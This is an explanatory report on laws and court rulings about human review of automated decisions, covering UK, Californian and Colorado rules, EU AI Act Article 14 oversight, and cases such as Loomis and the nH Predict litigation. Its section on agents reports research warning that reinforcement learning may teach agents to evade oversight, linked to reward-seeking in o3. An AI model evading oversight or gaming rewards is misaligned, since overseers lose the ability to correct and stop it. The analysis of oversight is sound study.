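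The UK gives companies much more freedom to automate decisions than the EU does. A UK lender can usually make solely automated decisions without showing that they are necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented, though stricter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data, such as health records. It must tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. These rules do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved before the decision is made, but a lender can lawfully automate without that involvement if it provides the safeguards.

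The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, so its wording may not be final. Even the final guidance would only give the ICO's reading of the statute and would not bind a court.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations define human involvement in similar terms, but more obligations depend on it. They apply to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone, must assess the risks, notify people in advance, and give them the right to opt out and to find out how it used the technology.

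Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology is not ADMT and the ADMT duties do not apply.

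The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records how companies and their critics argued over this definition while the agency was drafting it, and how the agency replied. Several business commenters wanted to change "relevant" information to "necessary" information, arguing that a reviewer could never examine everything that might be relevant. They also suggested that a reviewer should be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without having to review each one. The agency kept its wording but said that reviewers need not analyse "all" the information.

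Critics thought the definition was too weak. An earlier draft had also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, and they objected when the agency dropped that part. They warned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. One proposed amendment would have required reviewers to have enough time and resources, and to consider the developer's thorough description of the system's logic.

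The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the amendment, replying that a reviewer who must analyse the output must already have the time and resources to do so. That reading is reasonable, but an investigator would still have to work out how much time was necessary. The agency did not address the description of the system's logic. California therefore requires a reviewer to know how to use a score, whereas the ICO, in its draft, expects the reviewer to understand the logic behind it.

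### The incentive to claim a human

California's approach gives a business a good reason to involve people properly, but also a reason to say it has when it hasn't.

Suppose a California employer's software rejects 3,500 job applicants a month. If someone spent ten minutes properly reviewing each rejection, the ADMT rules would not apply. The employer could instead skip the reviews, send the notices and handle the opt-outs. Or it could have someone glance at each rejection for a minute and claim that this was human involvement.

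The one-minute check saves 525 hours a month compared with the proper review, or $252,000 a year if staff time costs $40 an hour. If the chance of being caught in any year were 5%, the penalty would have to exceed about $5 million to outweigh the saving on average. Most employers don't make legal decisions purely on this basis, but the penalty needed to deter token reviews depends heavily on the regulator's ability to detect them.

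Detection is difficult partly because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't send notices about ADMT. Applicants may therefore never learn that software scored them, and those who don't know are unlikely to complain.

Some commenters told the California Privacy Protection Agency that businesses had already used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools in employment decisions. The agency answered that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage". That is legally correct, because the exemption depends on what the reviewer does, not on how the employer describes it. But the agency still has to find the employers whose descriptions are wrong.

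The UK's test creates a similar incentive. The ICO advises organisations to record how a person was involved in a decision, and Uber lacked this kind of evidence in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal.

Laws that reserve a decision for a person offer no exemption, but a platform could still be tempted to save time by having an employee approve suspensions at one a minute. The main difference is the consequence if a court finds that the human contributed nothing. Under the Platform Work Directive, the suspension itself would be unlawful. In California, the employer could have rejected the same applicants by software alone, so its offence would be failing to provide the notices and rights that go with automation.

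### Colorado covers human decisions too

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) makes it much harder to avoid the rules by adding a person. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about credit, employment, housing or health care, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

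The lender's officers make 750 of its 4,250 monthly refusals. Under a test like California's, those 750 would fall outside the rules if the officers reviewed their cases properly. In Colorado, all 4,250 would normally be covered, because the officers' decisions also draw on the model's score.

After an adverse decision, the lender has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines in detail. The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have authority to approve, modify or override it. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which for a loan might include bank statements. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the types of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

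The definition also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". This is meant to prohibit rubber-stamping directly, but how a reviewer thinks is hard to prove. Upholding most refusals would not prove that a reviewer defaults to the output, because the model may usually be right. The primary evidence requirement is easier to enforce, because a log can record whether the reviewer opened the bank statements.

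Colorado makes developers partly responsible for the quality of human review. From 1 January 2027, they must give deployers instructions for that review, where applicable, and information about the system's known limitations. This would help a loan officer who knows a lot about borrowers but little about the model.

A company need only offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 5% of the lender's 4,250 refused applicants asked for a review, and each took 20 minutes, the work would take about 71 hours a month. A large lender would struggle to call that unreasonable, but a small one making many cheap loans might try. The attorney general must adopt rules implementing the right by 1 January 2027, which could leave less room for that argument. Applicants cannot sue under the act, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

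The Colorado law doesn't cover a tool that only summarises or organises information for a human, provided the tool doesn't produce a score, ranking or recommendation that materially influences the result. A company therefore gains little by exaggerating its reviewer's role before a decision, but it may want to play down the software's. It might say that a tool only summarises applicants' files, even though the summaries consistently put the reasons for refusal first.

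The five laws set these requirements for the person who decides or reviews:

| Law | Who | When | What information | What power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | A human being | Before a suspension or other restriction takes effect | Not specified | To take the decision |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Before a denial, delay or modification based on medical necessity | The provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | To determine medical necessity |
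| UK Articles 22A to 22D, as the ICO's draft reads them | Someone with the training to understand the system | Before each decision applies to the person | The relevant data and factors | To change the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Someone who can interpret the output | While making the decision | The output and other relevant information | To make or change the decision |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A trained person whom the deployer designates | After an adverse decision, on request | Primary evidence, and the output's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors | To approve, modify or override the decision |

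## The EU AI Act and the human who can override

The laws in the previous section concern a person who decides someone's case or reviews it. The EU AI Act regulates the AI system as a product, and it requires that people can oversee high-risk systems while they run. The Act classes two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, border control and assessing creditworthiness, which includes the lender's model. The second is AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

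A California employer can avoid some duties by properly involving a person in each decision, but the EU AI Act has no such exemption. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that, under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if a human resources manager signs off on the final hire. Similarly, the lender could take its refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having officers properly review every one, but its model would still be high-risk under the AI Act.

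### What the provider has to build

Article 14 is addressed mainly to the provider. The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The provider does the design work before the sale, but the oversight has to be possible afterwards. Evidence that contractors carefully ranked the model's answers during training would not show that anyone can oversee the system once it is in use.

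Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. A provider that knows its model misjudges self-employed applicants should therefore try to fix the model before relying on officers to find the mistakes.

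Under the third paragraph, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build in a button that suspends automatic refusals and specify that the lender must have someone watch the refusal rate during working hours. The provider has to identify measures of either kind before the system goes on the market, so a manual that only told the lender to "ensure human oversight" would hardly be enough.

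According to *Recital 73*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, human oversight measures should, where appropriate, include operational limits that the system itself cannot override.

### Five abilities

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table gives an example of how the lender's system might support each ability.

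| The overseer must be able to | At the lender |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates for different kinds of applicant, and a daily chart of refusals |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training with past cases in which the score was wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note that 0.62 is an estimated chance of repayment, not a mark out of one |
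| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to approve a refused applicant without asking a manager |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A switch that holds automatic refusals and sends them to officers |

The provision on automation bias is limited because overseers can be aware of the bias and still not resist it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override an alert, but does so with judgement partly learned from the system. Effective oversight needs some independence from the system, and a training course on automation bias would not restore that independence.

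The stop function has to bring the system to a halt in a "safe state", which depends on the system. For the lender, it would probably mean that pending applications wait for an officer. A stop would not qualify if the system's draft refusals still went out automatically.

None of the five abilities requires the overseer to approve decisions. The lender's system can issue 3,500 refusals a month without a signature and still comply with Article 14 if someone suitable is monitoring it and can intervene. The power to override must exist "in any particular situation", so the overseer must be able to open and reverse any of those refusals, but doesn't have to open them all. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 generally requires a switch. The lender must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts the same refusals as solely automated decisions.

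### Two people to confirm a match

The fifth paragraph does require approval. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not take any action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Without two such people available, the deployer cannot act on the identification.

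According to *Recital 73*, the rule is stricter because an incorrect match can have serious consequences. Incorrect matches can be common even when the software is accurate. Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces a day at a railway station, ten of them belonging to wanted people, and wrongly matches one face in 10,000. It would produce about ten incorrect matches a day. Even if it recognised all ten wanted people, about half of its matches would be wrong.

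Separate checks keep the second reviewer from simply following the first. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on oversight from European standards bodies, has clauses on keeping the reviewers independent and on technical measures to prevent the use of unreviewed identifications.

The two-person rule is narrow. It doesn't require anyone to check the faces that the system fails to match. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act's category of biometric identification also excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, so the rule doesn't apply if the lender compares an applicant's selfie with their passport photo.

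The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have some of its worst effects. It does not apply in these areas if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

People whom the police identify from recorded images still have some protection. The European Commission's *Article 26* bars law enforcement from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. This wording is close to that of the GDPR's Article 22. Article 26 requires more than a match, but it doesn't specify two people or separate checks.

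The police also need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must request it in advance or, failing that, without undue delay and within 48 hours. They need it to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, but not to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. The authority decides whether the police may use the system, which is separate from checking a match.

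### The people the deployer must supply

A stop button is useless if nobody at the lender is allowed to press it, so Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't define support, but it would reasonably include enough time and access to the relevant files. An officer who has the authority to halt all refusals but must clear 200 other cases that day lacks that support.

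Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people, they must tell those people.

The lender must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's rights even when staff follow the instructions. The software fault that wrongly refused 70 people a month could well meet this test. If the lender is a bank, it can meet the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

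In July 2026 the EU relaxed a separate duty to train staff about AI. Companies now need only support the development of "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have competence and training, so the change should matter less for them than for other staff.

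The lender may also depend on a company it has never dealt with. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on recruitment systems that use another company's general-purpose model. The provider of the recruitment system is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. It then can't pass that information on to the employer, who may struggle to oversee the system even with well-trained staff.

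### A signature or the power to stop

Baum and Laux argue that a person who only watches a system can give more protection than one who approves every decision. They read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR as a test of whether a human was present in the decision, which a routine signature could satisfy. Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who is prepared to oversee the system and able to do it effectively.

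Suppose a data supplier mistakenly starts sending the lender's system every applicant's monthly income with the last digit missing. An officer who spends a minute on each refusal sees a low income and a low score. Each refusal looks reasonable, so the officer might sign all 3,500 without noticing the error. Someone who spent the same 58 hours a month watching overall results would see the refusal rate jump and could stop the system that day.

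When an applicant's bank has wrongly recorded one missed payment, an overseer of the whole system would almost certainly not find the mistake, because it doesn't show up on a chart of refusals. An officer with enough time to read the file and telephone the applicant might find it. The argument for Article 14 is therefore strongest for faults that affect many people in the same way.

It also compares good oversight with a token signature, which European regulators already treat as no human involvement at all. Article 22 of the GDPR is therefore more demanding in practice than its wording suggests. Human monitoring can also fail. Baum and Laux cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", which describes how automation can make the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it. An overseer has to stay alert without the engagement of making the decisions.

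Article 14 also gives the refused applicant no rights. The right to have a person reconsider the refusal comes from the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, which may help an applicant decide whether to contest the result.

### Proving that oversight works

An authority inspecting the lender could see who oversees the system, what training that person had and whether the stop button works, but would find it much harder to tell whether that person would notice a serious fault and act on it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls Article 14 a "capability standard" and argues that regulators can verify the capability no better than customers can. They can observe only procedure, which is a poor substitute. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that the capability decays when the system is good, since people who rarely need to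 intervene get little practice.

Many companies may not even have the procedure in place. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show that the head of lending is responsible for the system, but not whether they have ever looked at it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives two reasons why testing is difficult: oversight depends heavily on its context, and there are no standards that testers can easily apply. Baum and Laux add that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". If the lender planted 20 wrongful refusals among its results each month and its overseers found 18, that would be better evidence than a training certificate. But Article 14 doesn't specify whether 90% is enough,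 and the overseers might do worse with kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Schwemer and Koivisto object that the Act presumes almost superhuman overseers, who monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop. They fear that oversight will become an empty shell when people have to watch systems they don't fully understand. The Act partly answers this by requiring providers to design systems that people can oversee. If no ordinary person could do the job with the tools supplied, the fault lies with the design. But an authority would still need a way to find that out, so the problem of testing remains.

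Bauer thinks that until the rules apply, contracts will have to settle whether human backup is real. A firm that sells AI-assisted work could promise to pay if the work fails. That promise would be costly for a firm whose human reviewers existed only on paper. To cover the customer's loss on average, the payment must be at least v/θ, where v is the loss and θ is the chance that the customer can prove the failure. If a failure costs the customer €100,000 and the customer can prove it half the time, the firm must promise at least €200,000.

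That promise works only if the firm can afford the payment and a court would enforce it. Some legal systems refuse to enforce agreed payments that far exceed the actual loss. In Bauer's model, θ also falls when the checker and the system rely on the same underlying AI model, because they tend to make the same mistakes, and the required payment then rises. The proposal remains theoretical, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as an interest that could justify a larger payment.

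### What changes with agents

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent is treated like any other AI system, according to the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. Coding agents are usually not high-risk, so Article 14 will rarely govern the permission prompts described earlier. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk.

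Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that collects an applicant's documents, checks their employment, estimates the chance of repayment and sends the decision, in about 12 steps. At 10,000 applications a month, the agent would take about 120,000 steps. A reviewer would need about 167 hours a month to look at each step for five seconds, which is too short to judge most of them.

A stop button is less useful when the agent acts quickly, because halting the agent doesn't recall a refusal it has already emailed. An officer can reverse the refusal the next day, but by then the applicant may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. The lender could reduce this problem by holding each refusal for a few hours, though applicants would get slower answers.

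Mistakes are also harder to notice in a long sequence of steps. If the agent looks up someone else with the same name in its second step, it may carry out all the later steps correctly and produce a convincing summary. An overseer who reads only the summary probably won't notice the mistake, so the system would need to show which records the agent used and where it found them.

Article 14 is harder to apply to an agent that changes its plans. The provider must identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, but the agent chooses its steps as it works and may try another plan when one fails. Although the provider can't list every plan in advance, it can restrict what the agent is able to do under any of them, for example by denying it access to applicants' social media. This matches the recital's idea of limits that the system cannot override.

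Baum and Laux expect such advance limits to still work when agents act too quickly or on too large a scale for people to react. Limits alone probably don't satisfy Article 14, though, because the overseer must also be able to override a particular output and stop the system. The draft standard has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may teach an agent to evade oversight, a risk related to the reward-seeking found in o3, and that an agent's behaviour may drift after release as it adapts to feedback. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That is a strict reading, and by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents that would confirm or correct it.

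### Dates, standards and guidance

None of these duties binds the lender yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month before that date. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

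Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the provider launches the lender's system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the lender could use it for years with no duty to have someone who can stop it. A lender that retrains its model every month would need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

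Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14's general wording into something engineers can build and test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The first standard to support the Act covers quality management in the provider's organisation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

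The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is further behind. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October. It sets out three kinds of measure: reviewing past results, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. In Baum and Laux's scheme, all three would normally put a person on the loop. Other clauses cover how quickly people must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and how to test for automation bias. Testing for this bias would go further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of it.

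The Commission must publish its final guidelines on high-risk classification by August 2027. They will help the lender's provider establish that its system is high-risk, but are not meant to explain how to oversee it. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission plans further guidelines to help companies comply.

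## What courts have asked of human reviewers outside data protection law

The AI Act's oversight rules do not apply until December 2027, so no court has had to enforce them. But judges have been ruling for years on what a person must add to a machine's output, in disputes about air travel, criminal sentences, tax and health insurance. They applied different laws and looked for different things from the human reviewer.

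### A match the reviewer can explain

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to hand over passenger name records (PNR), the booking details of people flying between the EU and other countries. A special unit in each member state runs these records through software that looks for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The software checks passengers against police databases and "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns that analysts consider suspicious. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that the directive requires someone to review every match individually "by non-automated means". In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer is in the loop, because the unit may not pass a match to the police until someone has reviewed it.

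In 2017 a human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law on passenger name record (PNR) data. Belgium lets associations do this without finding an affected passenger, according to *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*. The Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The case involved the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the outcome did not depend on Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice left the EU's PNR directive in force but limited the powers it grants to what is "strictly necessary", according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

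In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court noted that human reviewers had found at least five out of six of the passengers the software identified in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect matches.

The Court required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for judging whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The units must document their work so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

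The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review", because the directive requires criteria that people have set in advance. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to know why a program had produced a match, which would deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes both passages.

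Suppose one criterion flags passengers who paid cash for a one-way ticket less than a day before departure. A reviewer who knows this can look for an innocent explanation, such as a funeral. If the reviewer sees only "risk: 0.91", they can still investigate the passenger, but they don't know what needs explaining. A judge who later heard the passenger's complaint would have the same difficulty.

It is unclear how much machine learning the ruling excludes. A model that engineers train, test and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so the Court's first objection may not apply to it. The second objection would still apply if nobody could work out why the model had flagged a particular passenger. Having a person approve each new version of a model would therefore address only the first objection.

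### A score the judge is free to reject

American judges had already accepted a tool whose workings were secret. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee the police and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The scores rated him high risk, and the trial judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, from Today's General Counsel, reports that Loomis appealed his six-year sentence.

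Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process for two reasons. He could not challenge their scientific validity because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how it calculated them, and the scores took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he could not see how the tool weighed them.

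The court allowed the tool "by circumscribing its use", in the words of Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

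equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page from the tool's vendor, explains that Loomis's sentence met these conditions because other factors supported it. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, but that is hard to verify, even for the judge. Someone who has seen a high score may read the rest of the file differently, then sincerely believe that the file alone justified the sentence. The Court of Justice later asked in SCHUFA how strongly a bank's decision drew on a credit score, and a list of independent reasons would not settle that question either.

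The Wisconsin court's other safeguard was a written warning to judges with COMPAS scores. It states that the method is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. It also mentions studies suggesting that the tool may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

*Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that the warning will make judges meaningfully more sceptical. The warning tells judges that the tool has critics but not how strong the criticisms are, and most judges cannot evaluate the tool for themselves. They also face pressure to use risk assessments. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and a judge who reads the warning next to an 8 still doesn't know whether to treat the score as a 7 or a 4. *Algorithmic Injustice* goes further,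 arguing that the court failed to protect due process rights.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but raised a similar concern, writing separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. The Wisconsin court treated this ignorance as a reason to attach a warning, while under the later PNR ruling it would be a reason not to use the software.

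The difference is partly due to the human's role. A PNR reviewer starts with a name the software has flagged and has to find out whether there are grounds to suspect that passenger. A sentencing judge has a conviction, a criminal record and arguments from both sides, and could pass sentence without the score. Secrecy does less damage when the person has plenty of other evidence and uses it.

### A letter without a decision behind it

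Australia's Federal Court had to decide whether a letter from the Australian Taxation Office recorded a decision. The taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, owed $821,762.75 in tax and roughly $344,000 in interest, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*. He had asked the office to cancel the interest and let him pay a lump sum.

In a letter dated 8 December 2014, the tax office replied that it would accept $839,115.43, including the estimated interest. This was only about $17,000 more than the tax, so the letter appeared to cancel nearly all the interest. *'It is a bad look'* describes the letter as unsigned, with the Deputy Commissioner's name printed at the bottom. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

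An officer had produced the letter with a bulk-mailing template that did not allow changes to the text or the interest calculation. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already exercised its power to cancel the interest and could not decide the matter again in May 2016. The first judge disagreed because there was no evidence that an authorised officer had deliberated over or analysed the request, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018).

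Pintarich appealed and lost by two votes to one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision normally requires both a mental process by which someone reaches a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but nobody had concluded that the tax office should cancel the interest. The letter was therefore not a decision, and the office was free to make one later.

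Justice Kerr dissented. He pointed out that government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, sometimes without any human thought about the individual case. In his view, the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies decide things. He also thought it unfair to let an agency issue something that looked like a decision, then disown it because of what had or had not gone on in an official's mind, which the person receiving the letter has no way of knowing.

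Kerr's objection is strongest for systems that are meant to run without people. Suppose a government loan scheme used the lender's software and automatically refused 3,500 applicants a month. If a decision always needs a human mental process, the scheme would have made no decision about any of them, and they might have nothing to challenge in court. Parliament can prevent this by passing a law that treats a computer's output as the official's decision, as Australia's migration legislation does for some visas. The majority's reasoning is easier to defend on the facts of the case, because the tax office had not set up its template to decide anything about interest.

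The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, finding that it had little prospect of success. The Tax Institute (2018) published a commentary complaining that the legal debate about what counts as a decision was of almost no practical help in running a modern tax system.

The lack of human thought helped the agency in *Pintarich*, whereas Uber lost the Amsterdam cases because it could not show that its staff had contributed enough to the decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR treats an automated result as a decision and gives the person extra rights because no human was involved. The Australian majority treated the lack of human thought as a reason to find that there was no decision, so Pintarich could not rely on the letter he had received.

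### A promise that clinicians decide

The American litigation over nH Predict concerns what the insurer UnitedHealth told its customers. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The plans cover care after a hospital stay, for example in a nursing facility. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need that care by comparing them with similar past patients.

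Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026).

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. They also allege that patients who appeal win over 90% of the time. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that this is the source of the "90% error rate" often quoted online. The figure covers only denials that were appealed, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 patients with denials, about 200 would appeal and about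 180 would win. We can't infer from the appeals how many of the other 99,800 denials were mistaken, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it describes a review queue in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who have eight to twelve weeks of training. According to UnitedHealth, only these physicians deny care on medical grounds, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana, which faces a similar lawsuit over the same tool, also says that its physicians make these decisions.

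UnitedHealth does say that coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue. Even on this account, the tool can influence when someone first asks whether to stop paying. A physician may then decide independently, or may treat the predicted date as the normal time to stop. Potter also refers to internal documents showing that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projections, which is about five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. The target probably applied to averages rather than to each patient, but it would still give staff a reason to follow the tool.

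The court has not decided which account is true. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, so the opinion contains no finding that software denied anyone care. The same reasoning about Medicare law might also prevent a state law such as California's SB 1120 from protecting patients in these plans.

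The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The court can check whether the company kept that promise without judging whether nH Predict was a reasonable tool, a question for federal Medicare law. An insurer that had made no promise about who decides might have faced no claim.

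The promise specifies who decides, but not how much time they must take or whether they may follow a computer's recommendation. If a physician opened every file but always stopped payment on the predicted date, UnitedHealth could argue that a physician had decided, and the plaintiffs could reply that the physician had only passed on the software's decision.

A magistrate judge's *Order* (2026) from March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether nH Predict was "designed to supplant physician decision-making", how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommend care, and how its AI review board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code, but evidence about incentives and training is probably more useful because the dispute is about what the clinicians did with the tool's estimates. The judge left the question of whether nH Predict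 made coverage decisions for later in the case.

The case was still at the evidence stage in September 2026. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth again denied the main allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, which meant the plaintiffs could not yet represent other patients. In May, the court had planned for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

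### One review under four tests

Suppose a reviewer receives a file and a risk score that nobody can explain. The reviewer reads the file for five minutes, is free to disagree, and concludes that the score is right. The table shows how this review might fare under the approach in each case. The comparison is rough because none of these courts was setting a rule for the others' fields.

| Case | What the human must contribute | Would this review be enough? | If the contribution is missing |
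|---|---|---|---|
| *Ligue des droits humains* | An individual check of a match whose reasons people can understand | Probably not, because nobody knows why the software flagged the person | The authorities cannot act on the match |
| *Loomis* | A judgement that other reasons independently support | Yes, if the reviewer has seen the warnings and gives those reasons | The sentence violates due process |
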